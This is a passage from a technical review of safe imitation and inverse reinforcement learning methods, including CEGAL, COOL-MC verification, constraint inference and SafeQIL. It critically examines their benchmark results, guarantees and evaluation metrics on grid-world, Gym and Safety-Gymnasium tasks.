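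These paths have average features, just as the expert's demonstrations do. While plain apprenticeship learning only separates the expert from the policies found so far, Zhou and Li's method, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), also separates the safe policies from the counterexamples. It chooses the reward weights w, with a size of at most 1, to maximize the smallest value of

w · [ k(μ(π*) − μ(π)) + (1 − k)(μ(π′) − μ(bad)) ].

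Here μ(π*) contains the expert's expected features, π and π′ can be any of the safe policies found so far, and μ(bad) contains the features of any counterexample found so far. The number k, between 0 and 1, balances closeness to the expert against distance from the counterexamples. At k = 1 the formula is that of plain apprenticeship learning, and at k = 0 only the distance from the counterexamples matters.

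The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the rule, set k to 1 and set a lower bound for k at 0. Take the plain apprentice's policy as the first candidate.
2. Compute the candidate's probability of harm.
3. If the candidate is safe and its features are within ε of the expert's, return it. If it is safe but not that close, add it to the safe set, raise the lower bound to the current k and reset k to 1.
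4. If the candidate is unsafe, add its counterexample and move k halfway toward the lower bound. If k is already within 0.00001 of the bound, stop and return the safe policy whose features are closest to the expert's.
5. Find new weights, compute the best policy for them and return to step 2.

If every candidate is unsafe, the search ends quickly, because 17 halvings bring k from 1 to within 0.00001 of zero. Each safe candidate raises the lower bound, which cannot exceed 1, and Zhou and Li use this to prove that the search terminates. But the bound may rise by as little as 0.000005 at a time, so the proof allows for hundreds of thousands of rounds, while the experiments stopped after 50.

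### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and Li prove that if the initial policy satisfies the rule, the policy that CEGAL returns also satisfies it and has features at least as close to the expert's as those of the initial policy. The safety guarantee follows almost directly from the algorithm's design, since it returns only policies that have passed the check. The performance guarantee is weak because, in the worst case, the algorithm returns the initial policy unchanged, and in the grid world that can be a policy that stays in the first cell.

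The guarantee also depends on having a safe policy to begin with. A related tool, PRISM-games, can compute the safest policy the model allows. If even that policy violates the safety limit, no policy can satisfy it, and the designer has to relax the limit or change the task. Since the theorem allows a safe but useless result, the experiments have to measure how much performance the method retains.

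### The grid world and its selected demonstrations

On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent travels from the upper left corner to the lower right. At each step it may stay or move to an adjacent cell, but with a 20% chance it moves at random instead. The expert follows the best policy for the true reward, which is low in the unsafe cells, and still has a 24.6% probability of entering one within 64 steps. For the plain apprentice, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, the probability is 82.6%. For CEGAL's policy, it is 19.0% when the limit on this probability is set to 20%, and 4.2% when the limit is 5%.

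None of the 10,000 demonstrations entered an unsafe cell, so they cannot be an unselected sample of 64-step runs by this expert. Each such run has a 24.6% chance of entering one, so an unselected sample would contain about 2,460 runs with an entry. The probability that it would contain none is about 1 in 10¹²²⁶.

The plain apprentice therefore learned only from demonstrations filtered to exclude the expert's unsafe runs, so its 82.6% probability of harm cannot come from copying them. The reward it inferred barely distinguished the unsafe cells from their neighbors. The experiment is good evidence that training only on safe demonstrations can produce a policy far more dangerous than the expert's, but it does not show how the plain method would have performed with all of the expert's runs.

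CEGAL also used the locations of the unsafe cells, which plain apprenticeship learning did not have. Zhou and Li did not test whether subtracting a penalty from the inferred reward in those cells would have worked as well.

### Cart-pole and mountain-car

The other two tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control problems. In cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it for up to 200 steps. Harm occurs if the pole leans more than 20° to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the center on the same side. In mountain-car, a weak car must build momentum by rocking back and forth in a valley until it can reach the top on the right, all within 66 steps. Harm occurs if the car exceeds a speed limit near either edge. For each task, Zhou and Li used 2,000 demonstrations that contained no violations.

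| Policy | Cart-pole: probability of harm | Cart-pole: mean steps balanced | Mountain-car: probability of harm | Mountain-car: mean steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apprentice | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Fails |
| CEGAL, 60% limit | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| CEGAL, 50% limit | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| CEGAL, 40% limit | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| CEGAL, 30% limit | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
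| CEGAL, 25% limit | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| CEGAL, 20% limit | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Fails |
| CEGAL, 15% limit | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
| CEGAL, 10% limit | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| CEGAL, 5% limit | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |

Every CEGAL policy kept the probability of harm within its limit. In cart-pole, the 10% limit reduced that probability from 49.1% to 7.2%, but it also reduced the balancing time from 165 to 136 steps. The 5% limit reduced the balancing time to about half that of the plain apprentice. In mountain-car, the policy for the 20% limit never reached the top in time. These limits are still very loose for a task in which a violation could kill someone.

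The safest policies do almost nothing. In cart-pole, the cart stays near the center and the pole falls, which the rule does not count as harm. In mountain-car, the car stays at the bottom of the valley.

The demonstrations were better than any learned policy on both measures. In cart-pole, they kept the pole up for all 200 steps without a violation, and in mountain-car the expert needed 40 steps on average. Safety and performance did not conflict, at least in these recorded runs, so the losses in the table probably come largely from the chosen features, the model or the search. The plain apprentice in mountain-car is a weak baseline. It had not come within ε of the expert after 50 rounds, so its 69.2% partly reflects poor imitation.

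### Why a stricter limit can give a riskier policy

In cart-pole, the 25% limit produced a policy with a 9.3% probability of harm, but the stricter 20% limit produced one with 17.2%. In mountain-car, the probability of harm also rose when the limit was tightened from 60% to 50%.

The limit only caps the probability of harm, so the search may end well below it. Each set of reward weights yields one policy, and a small change in the weights may leave that policy unchanged or alter its actions in many states, so the probability of harm changes in jumps. The limit also determines which candidates enter the safe set and how many paths a counterexample contains. These determine the next weights, so two nearby limits can lead to very different candidates. When the search ends without a close match to the expert, CEGAL returns the safe policy whose features are closest to the expert's, which may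 be neither the safest policy nor the one that balances longest.

As a result, CEGAL can miss better policies. The policy it found under the 25% limit also satisfies the 20% limit, and is safer and balances longer than the policy it returned for the 20% limit. A user could run the search at several limits and keep the best result. The table has one learned policy per limit, so it's unclear how much the results would vary in a repeat search with new data.

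### Two systems in one table

For cart-pole and mountain-car, Zhou and Li computed the probability of harm on a finite model, but measured the number of steps by running each policy 5,000 times in the simulator. They built the model from sampled data because they did not assume that they knew the simulators' dynamics. The simulator runs could also have provided a violation rate to compare with the computed probability, but the published table does not include one.

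If such a model assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the computed probability of harm within T steps can be wrong by up to Tδ. In the 200-step cart-pole task, an error of 0.1% per step allows a difference of 20 percentage points. A finite model also has to group continuous positions and speeds into a limited number of states, which adds error. The 0.04% for the strictest limit is therefore exact for the model but weak evidence about the probability of harm in the simulator. The grid world does not have this problem because its model is the task itself.

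### How the cost grows

Zhou and Li timed the four main computations in each round: finding the best policy, its expected features, its probability of harm and a counterexample. Together they took about 1.4 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid, 3.3 seconds on a 32 × 32 grid and 57 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid. The 64 × 64 grid has four times as many states as the 32 × 32 grid (4,096) but took 17 times as long. At 57 seconds per round, 50 rounds would take about 47 minutes. The model checker accounted for 23 of the 57 seconds, so a faster checker alone would still leave at least 34 seconds per round.

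The time for model checking grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a model with just ten values for each has 10¹⁴ states.

Additional agents have the same effect. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extended CEGAL to two agents on an 8 × 8 grid, which have 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint states. Without the safety check, the agents' probabilities of entering an unsafe cell were 92% and 87%. With the check and a limit of 25%, they were 34% and 26%. The check reduced the risk considerably, but both agents still exceeded the limit. If the computation had matched Zhou and Li's theorem, the algorithm would not have returned these policies. The probabilities cover 4,096 joint steps, so they are not comparable with those for 64 steps.

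On a 16 × 16 grid, with 65,536 joint states, one round took about 1 hour and 46 minutes. But Zhao's agents acted independently and never affected each other, so a checker could have analyzed each one separately on a model with 256 states. Zhou and Li's program took 1.5 seconds per round on a grid of that size. A joint model is worth the extra computation only when agents interact, for instance because they may collide.

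### Checking neural networks state by state

A policy often visits only part of the state space, and a model checker can leave out the rest. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool, COOL-MC, that does this. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC computes the policy's action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each added state. The policy may be a neural network of any size, because the tool uses only its chosen action in each state.

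Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used the model-checking tool COOL-MC to check 100 policies trained by behavior cloning. Each policy controlled a taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. All 100 learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Of these, 82 completed the five jobs with probability 1. Some of the other 18 sometimes finished, and others never did.

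The 18 failures must come from errors in fitting the data, because the demonstrations contained the best action for every state in the model. A study that trained and checked a single policy would have had an 82% chance of reporting perfect success, which is a good reason to check several seeds even when the check is exact.

Gross and colleagues then gave longer tasks to five of the successful policies, which had all visited the same states and taken the same actions with five jobs. With seven jobs, their probabilities of finishing were 0%, 0%, 17.6%, 94% and 100%. With eight jobs, only one could finish, with a probability of 23%, and with nine jobs none could. The original proof was correct, but it applied only to the task in the model.

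The full taxi model has 72,064 states. When Gross and colleagues allowed only actions that at least one of the five policies would choose, 6,209 states remained. In this smaller model, it was still possible to complete all ten jobs with certainty.

The saving depends on the task. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a model with 717 states. The policy could still reach all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. Gross first cloned the best treatment policy for the model, then continued with reinforcement learning, using a safety filter that replaced every non-optimal action. The final policy had a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest possible in this model, compared with 63.3% for the worst possible policy. Gross checked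 only the final policy, so the result does not show what the later training added to cloning.

Although the policy scored perfectly, the input with the most influence on its decision in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross warns that such a policy may be continuing earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it could fail where doses and condition are less closely related than in the model. The model was built from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, grouped into a few hundred typical conditions. Its survival probabilities therefore have the same limitation as the cart-pole results, and Gross states that they should not guide medical practice.

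### Checking a simpler copy

Some networks are too hard to check directly, especially when several agents exchange messages. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) therefore trained decision trees, which choose actions through a series of simple tests, to imitate neural networks that steer a team of drones. They then checked the trees with PRISM. The drones search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid for up to 200 steps, and the probability of any collision must stay below 1%.

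For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. The model checker computed a 0.3% collision probability for the trees, while the original networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes. Other safety measures differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The trees matched the networks less closely on the task itself, with a 43.8% probability of capturing all three targets, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

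This close agreement in safety was observed but is not guaranteed. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound adds the disagreement rate times the number of steps to the networks' collision probability, by the same reasoning that limits a cloned policy's chance of a mistake to Tε. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the trees would have to disagree with the networks less than about once in 29,000 steps.

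The model of the team is also approximate. Farooq and Iqbal checked each pair of drones separately and added up the collision probabilities. The sum is an upper bound for the whole team if the probability for each pair is correct, but each pair's behavior depends on the other drones, whose movements they estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. For three drones, they could also check the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% for the sum. For seven drones, simulation gave 0.38%, compared with 0.41% for the sum.

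Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error from these estimates at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives 2.09%, about twice the limit. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% per pair gives a sum of 1.35%, which is also above the limit.

The calculation took 18 minutes for three drones and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven. The evidence that it is accurate for the original networks comes from comparing it with simulation, so the simulated collision rate is more direct evidence of their safety. The trees are more useful for finding which situations lead to collisions, because a person can read the tests along a dangerous path through the tree.

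### Memory, continuous motion and the return to sampling

All the policies that COOL-MC checked choose an action from the current state alone. A policy that sees only part of its surroundings may need to remember earlier observations. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Carr, Jansen and colleagues trained networks with memory for such tasks, then restricted the memory to a finite number of states so that the policy could be checked. They used the results of each check to train the network further. Their method improved on the solving times and model sizes of earlier methods for these problems by up to a factor of about 1,000.

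*Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) tests policies for robotic systems with proofs rather than probabilities. The policies are learned from an optimizing controller, which supplies demonstrations as the learner needs them. A verifier either proves that a candidate policy will reach its target or rejects it with a counterexample. In two case studies, the verified policies ran many orders of magnitude faster than the controller. A yes-or-no proof suits tasks in which no violation is acceptable, but it cannot show how close a rejected policy came to being safe.

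Zhou and Li later worked on *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), in which a safety controller predicts violations a few steps ahead, without computing a probability of harm, and corrects the policy. The policy then learns from the corrections. In a version of mountain-car with a speed limit at the top, the original policy took 83.8 steps on average and broke the limit in every run shown. Learning directly from the corrections produced a safe policy that averaged 89.3 steps. A second version of the method, which also keeps the new policy close to the original, reduced the average to 84.9.

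The evidence for safety was that the controller no longer intervened in a sample of runs, 20 per round of training. A policy that needed a correction in 5% of runs would pass a 20-run test 36% of the time. In return, Zhou and colleagues could use continuous actions without listing every state. They also applied the method to a simulated car for which they had only an approximate model of the dynamics.

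## Simulated tasks where the learner may practice

Most control tasks have too many states for a model checker, so researchers usually run the trained policy in a simulator and add up its cost. A simulator also lets a policy practice, which methods trained only on stored data cannot do. In many of these tests, the simulator records the true cost but the learner never sees it, so the tests measure how well it can learn to act safely from demonstrations.

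### The robots, the hazards and the hidden cost

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expanded Safety Gym into a larger set of tasks for the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task's name gives the robot, the goal and the difficulty level. In PointGoal1, a simple robot called Point drives to a marked position, which moves to a new random place whenever the robot reaches it. Other robots include a car, an ant and the four-legged Doggo. In Push tasks the robot moves a box to a goal, in Button tasks it touches whichever button is highlighted, and in Circle tasks it earns reward for following a circle that runs partly outside the permitted area.

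Depending on the task, the robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, hits a pillar, disturbs a fragile vase or crosses a boundary. Some Button tasks add moving obstacles. The simulator returns reward and cost as separate numbers after each step, so researchers can leave the cost out of training and use it only for evaluation. The robot's sensors still detect the hazards, but the learner receives no signal that they are harmful.

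These tasks are hard even for learners trained with the true cost. On PointGoal1, PPO, which does not use the cost, had a return of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2. Ji and colleagues also trained eight constrained learners with the true cost and a budget of 25. Their returns ranged from 8.2 to 20.5, and only four met the budget.

Liu, Luo and colleagues used simpler limits for their MuJoCo robots. A simulated cheetah, ant and walker may not back up more than three units, a swimmer may not advance more than half a unit, and a pendulum on a cart may not go too far left, where the reward is higher. Each limit is a single line, so researchers can easily check whether the learner has recovered it.

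### A price on a known cost

If the learner may see the cost, the simplest way to add safety is to charge for it. A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, is a price per unit of cost that training raises when the policy is too costly and lowers when it is not. Cheng and colleagues (2023) added such a price to GAIL, and Shao and colleagues call the result Lagrangian GAIL. Their own version, Cost-Constrained Lagrangian (CCIL), works in the same way:

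1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions and costs.
2. Train a classifier D to give values near 1 to the policy's state-action pairs and near 0 to the expert's.
3. Reward each pair with −log D(s, a), which is large when the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Update the policy to increase this reward minus λ times the cost.
5. Compare the policy's mean episodic cost J with the limit d, and set the new price to λ + α(J − d), where α is a small step size.

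With α = 0.01, a limit of 50 and a cost of 75, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.25 in one round. If the cost then drops to 40, the multiplier falls by 0.1. Because the multiplier responds to costs that have already occurred, it tends to overshoot. It keeps rising until the policy is too cautious, then falls until the policy is unsafe again. Papadopoulos and Vouros note in their 2025 paper that this oscillation can make learning unstable, and that the result depends on the multiplier's starting value. Ji and colleagues observed the oscillation in training, where PPO-Lagrangian was far above or far below its cost limit more often than CPO. The swings shrank when the multiplier also responded to the trend in the cost and to its accumulated excess over the limit.

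CCIL takes the expert's mean cost as its limit. For Lagrangian GAIL, which needs a stated limit, Shao and colleagues chose 90% of the cost of the cheapest expert episode. They also tested two variants, MALM and CVAG. MALM holds back 30% of each batch of practice data and uses it to further adjust the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to cost. CVAG has no multiplier. When the policy's cost exceeds the expert's, the update only reduces cost, and otherwise it only improves the imitation.

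The comparison covered six Safety Gym tasks and six MuJoCo tasks with limits on speed, action size or contact forces. Each method learned from ten demonstrations per task and was run with five seeds. The plain baselines were behavior cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn, which learns one value function in place of GAIL's classifier and policy. The averages below come from the results for the individual tasks.

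| Method | Sees the cost | Average share of the expert's return | Tasks with more cost than the expert | Largest excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | 57% | 7 of 12 | 393 |
| IQ-Learn | No | 9% | 3 of 12 | 417 |
| GAIL | No | 83% | 12 of 12 | 392 |
| Lagrangian GAIL | Yes | 70% | 8 of 12 | 13 |
| CCIL | Yes | 73% | 7 of 12 | 11 |
| MALM | Yes | 75% | 6 of 12 | 13 |
| CVAG | Yes | 65% | 5 of 12 | 5 |

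Knowing the cost helped most by preventing very large violations. GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on every task, by up to 392 unsafe steps per episode, while none of the four cost-aware methods exceeded it by more than 13.3. Preventing these violations lowered the return somewhat. IQ-Learn seldom exceeded the expert's cost, but mainly because it learned little.

On PointGoal1, the cost penalty did not help CCIL or Lagrangian GAIL. They exceeded the expert's cost by 9.6 and 9.0, compared with 7.3 for plain GAIL. Behavior cloning and MALM did not exceed the expert's cost, and they earned 81% and 95% of the expert's return.

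The limit was loose, because the expert on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 51.1, slightly more than the 48.2 that a PPO policy that ignored safety had in Safety-Gymnasium. The two versions of the task differ, so the comparison is rough, but a method could apparently match this expert's cost and be no safer than an ordinary reinforcement learner.

Shao and colleagues also report a combined score, which subtracts 1.2 times the relative excess cost from the share of the expert's return. For behavior cloning on the cheetah, this formula gives −0.16 when applied to their figures, but the published score is −6.16. The separate figures for return and excess cost are therefore a better guide.

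### Inferring what the expert avoids

When no cost signal is available, a learner can try to infer the constraint from safe demonstrations. It usually needs to know the task reward so that it can identify where the expert gave up reward to avoid something.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate which constraints best explain an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the expert takes each permitted path with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Suppose there are only two paths, a short one with a reward of 10 and a long one with a reward of 8. If both are permitted, the expert should take the long path only 12% of the time, so five demonstrations that all take it have a probability of about 1 in 41,000. If the short path is forbidden, the same demonstrations have a probability of 1. The algorithm adds the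 constraint that raises this probability most, then repeats. They tested it on simulated behavior and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, extended the method to continuous states and actions. A neural network φ(s, a) estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether an action is permitted in a state. Training alternates between the policy and this network:

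1. Train a policy to maximize the known reward while keeping its inferred cost, 1 − φ, within a small budget. This step usually involves a Lagrange multiplier.
2. Run the policy and compare its state-action pairs with the expert's.
3. Raise φ for the expert's pairs and lower it for the policy's.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

The changes in step 3 largely cancel in places where both the expert and the policy go, so φ falls mainly where the policy collects reward and the expert does not go. A constraint that forbids everything the expert never did would also fit the data, so the objective includes an extra term that discourages unnecessary restrictions.

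Demonstrations of several tasks can rule out some of these excessive constraints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses tasks that share one constraint. If an expert has no reason to cross a patch of ground in one task but crosses it in another, the shared constraint must allow crossing it.

The formula for a whole run can also be too strict because it multiplies φ over all steps. If φ is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, the product is only 0.00004, so the run is scored as almost certainly forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this can make a policy overly conservative, and that high rewards can also draw it into states where φ is uncertain.

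### The first common benchmark

Researchers originally tested constraint inference on tasks they built themselves, often with few states and no randomness. In 2023, Liu, Luo and colleagues published a benchmark with shared tasks and demonstrations. The team produced the demonstrations by training PPO-Lagrangian with the true constraint and keeping only the runs without violations.

They compared four methods, all of which received the task reward. The first is Malik and colleagues' method, described above. The second is the GAIL-style penalty method, whose uneven results appeared earlier. It adds log ζ to the reward, where ζ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the behavior is permitted. The third uses a binary classifier's output as the cost. The fourth is their own method, VICRL, which estimates a range of plausible values for φ instead of a single one and tries to satisfy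 all the values it samples. Each table cell gives the violation rate over 100 runs, followed by the feasible reward.

| Task | GAIL-style penalty | Binary classifier | Malik and colleagues' method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.9 | 58%; 5.7 | 73%; 1.0 | 39%; 6.6 |
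| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |

VICRL had the highest feasible reward on three tasks, but the GAIL-style penalty had or tied for the lowest violation rate on four. On the pendulum and the swimmer, every method broke the limit in at least 39% of runs, which is a poor result for constraints that are each a single line.

Liu, Luo and colleagues then added unsafe runs to the cheetah demonstrations. Violations increased as the share of unsafe runs rose from 20% to 80%, especially for the GAIL-style penalty and the binary classifier. Malik and colleagues' method was the most robust, although it also deteriorated sharply at 80%. Moderate random noise in the robot's movements sometimes reduced violations, because it led the learner to infer a stricter constraint.

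The benchmark has no plain imitation baseline, since even the GAIL-style method used the task reward. Its results therefore cannot show whether inferring a constraint works better than copying safe demonstrations.

### SafeQIL on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros included plain GAIL in their 2026 test of SafeQIL, short for Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning. SafeQIL learns how promising each action is, given that states unlike the demonstrations may be unsafe, without trying to recover the constraint.

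A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The value of a step is then roughly

φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s),

where r is the task reward. With a reward of 1, a step is worth 0.89 if φ is 0.9, 0.15 if φ is 0.5, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. The robot therefore earns reward in familiar states and pays a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which gives it a reason to return to familiar ground. SafeQIL also finds the recorded state closest to each unfamiliar one and uses its estimated future reward as an upper bound, so that unfamiliar states do not look more attractive than the demonstrations. Apart from these changes, training follows soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

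A person controlled the robots by keyboard and recorded 40 zero-cost demonstrations of each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every learning method trained with three seeds, and each trained policy ran for 40 test episodes. GAIL also used SAC, while VICRL and Malik and colleagues' method, which Papadopoulos and Vouros call ICRL, used PPO. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested ICRL both with its own best settings and with VICRL's. The number after ± is the standard deviation, taken over the three seeds for the learning methods.

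| Mean cost | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 29.3 ± 8.4 | 70.1 ± 73.0 | 57.2 ± 30.0 |
| GAIL | 44.8 ± 18.6 | 34.0 ± 28.0 | 98.2 ± 81.5 | 88.0 ± 10.6 |
| ICRL, own settings | 62.6 ± 9.9 | 177.9 ± 6.7 | 222.0 ± 173.6 | 203.1 ± 37.2 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 42.8 ± 35.4 | 34.1 ± 16.7 | 145.9 ± 23.5 | 178.8 ± 60.7 |
| VICRL | 63.0 ± 10.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 34.7 ± 23.4 | 55.8 ± 71.5 |
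| SAC, no constraint | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 392.2 ± 4.4 | 299.3 ± 20.6 | 245.4 ± 28.5 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Mean return | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 27.1 ± 4.1 | −3.8 ± 3.1 | −0.6 ± 0.7 |
| GAIL | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 9.6 | 0.1 ± 4.7 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 ± 1.3 | 28.4 ± 17.4 | 0.3 ± 2.2 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 ± 4.9 | 8.2 ± 17.1 | −15.8 ± 13.0 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
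| VICRL | 21.9 ± 1.2 | 26.3 ± 0.7 | −14.1 ± 10.8 | −9.1 ± 8.6 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 ± 0.2 | 58.8 ± 0.7 | 19.5 ± 3.5 | 1.5 ± 0.0 |
| Human | 11.4 ± 1.6 | 24.3 ± 4.0 | 14.1 ± 5.7 | 7.5 ± 1.8 |

SafeQIL had a lower mean cost than unconstrained SAC on all four tasks, and the spreads do not overlap. It was still far less safe than the person it learned from, and it would fail every task under the cost budget of 25 that Ji and colleagues used. Of the 20 results for the five methods that learned from demonstrations, only VICRL's on PointCircle2 would pass. VICRL's return on that task was also slightly higher than the human's.

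SafeQIL's advantage over GAIL is much less certain, and three seeds are too few to confirm it. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's mean cost was 10.6 lower, with an uncertainty of about 11 estimated from the spreads. The difference was 28 on CarButton1, with an uncertainty of about 63, and 31 on CarPush2, with an uncertainty of about 18. SafeQIL had the lower mean cost on all four tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two methods had the same expected cost.

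GAIL had the higher mean return on three of the four tasks, although it was the only learning method that did not receive the task reward. This makes SafeQIL's returns less impressive. The effect on cost is harder to judge, because the task reward also encourages a learner to cut through hazards, while GAIL gains nothing by doing so. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the part of SafeQIL that pursues task reward in familiar states, its cost on PointGoal1 fell from 34.2 to 15.4 and its return from 5.3 to 2.7. A version of GAIL that also received the task reward would have made the comparison fairer.

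In the two constraint-inference runs with costs of about 63 on PointGoal1, the inferred constraints probably had little effect, and the gap to unconstrained SAC, whose cost was 49.2, comes mainly from the training algorithm. The constraint-inference methods train with PPO, and unconstrained PPO had costs of 61.0 and 57.2 under the two groups of settings. Its returns, 23.6 and 26.7, were also close to those of the two runs.

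### Negative returns and tasks nobody solved

Reward in these tasks comes from progress toward the goal, so a robot that never moves earns about zero. On CarButton1, SafeQIL's return was −3.8 and VICRL's was −14.1, both worse than standing still. VICRL's cost of 34.7 there is the lowest of any learner, but a robot that does not do the task seldom needs to go near the hazards.

Hiding the cost does not seem to be the main difficulty on CarButton1 or CarPush2. When Ji and colleagues gave eight constrained learners the true cost, the learners earned returns between −3.2 and 1.3 on CarButton1 and between −0.3 and 0.6 on CarPush2. The human demonstrator earned 14.1 and 7.5 at zero cost, so safe solutions exist, but the learners did not find them.

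On PointGoal1, by contrast, one of the learners with access to the cost had a return of 18.8 at a cost of 20.5, compared with SafeQIL's return of 5.3 at a cost of 34.2. Comparisons between the two papers are only approximate. On CarPush2, for example, Ji and colleagues report a cost of 46.9 for unconstrained PPO, while Papadopoulos and Vouros report 316.5 and 238.6.

### How the paper names a winner

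Papadopoulos and Vouros name one winner per task. If every method has a higher cost than unconstrained SAC, the one with the lowest cost wins. Otherwise, the winner is the method with the highest trade-off ratio among those with a lower cost than SAC. This ratio is the percentage of SAC's cost removed divided by the percentage of SAC's return lost. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL removed 30.4% of the cost and lost 80.8% of the return, so its ratio is 0.38, compared with 0.12 for GAIL. A second version of the calculation adds one standard deviation to the mean cost and subtracts one standard deviation from the mean return, which penalizes methods whose results vary widely across seeds.

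By this rule, VICRL wins PointCircle2 with a ratio of 1.78, just ahead of SafeQIL with 1.71. Plain GAIL wins CarPush2 with 1.30, compared with 0.54 for SafeQIL. On CarButton1, GAIL has the higher ratio on the means alone (0.68 to 0.64), but SafeQIL leads when the spreads are included (0.39 to 0.34), and the paper names SafeQIL the winner. Counting CarButton1, SafeQIL wins two of the four tasks.

The ratio has two serious faults. A robot that stays put in a safe place always scores 1, so it would beat SafeQIL on PointGoal1, where SafeQIL is the winner. The ratio also fails for policies that improve on SAC in both cost and return. On CarPush2, the human had no cost and five times SAC's return, so the "return lost" is −397% and the ratio is −0.25. That would rank the human's policy below every learned policy, although it is the best in the table.

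Papadopoulos and Vouros also used the hidden cost to tune each method's settings, in most cases separately for each task, to improve the trade-off between return and cost. For SafeQIL, they tried several values of a setting that controls how smooth the discriminator is. Someone without a cost signal could not tune a method this way, so all the learned policies might be less safe.

### What more demonstrations and missing parts changed

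More demonstrations did not reliably lower the cost. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's mean cost was 34.2 with 40 demonstrations, 29.5 with 80, 34.1 with 160 and 43.9 with 320. GAIL's mean cost with the same numbers of demonstrations was 44.8, 47.0, 46.4 and 40.5. With 320, GAIL had a slightly lower cost and a slightly higher return than SafeQIL. On CarPush2, both methods had higher costs with 320 demonstrations than with 40.

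Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted over several days of recording. If the demonstrator passed the same obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, the data would pair similar states with conflicting actions. They did not test this explanation, and with only three seeds, some of the pattern may be chance.

The researchers also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on PointGoal1. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the mean cost rose to 45.0 and the return fell to 1.1. Without the upper bound taken from the nearest demonstration, the mean cost was lower than with the full method, at 29.0, and the return was 4.3. But the spread of the cost grew from 2.7 to 14.0, and the researchers conclude that the bound makes the results more consistent.

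### Whether a separate constraint is needed

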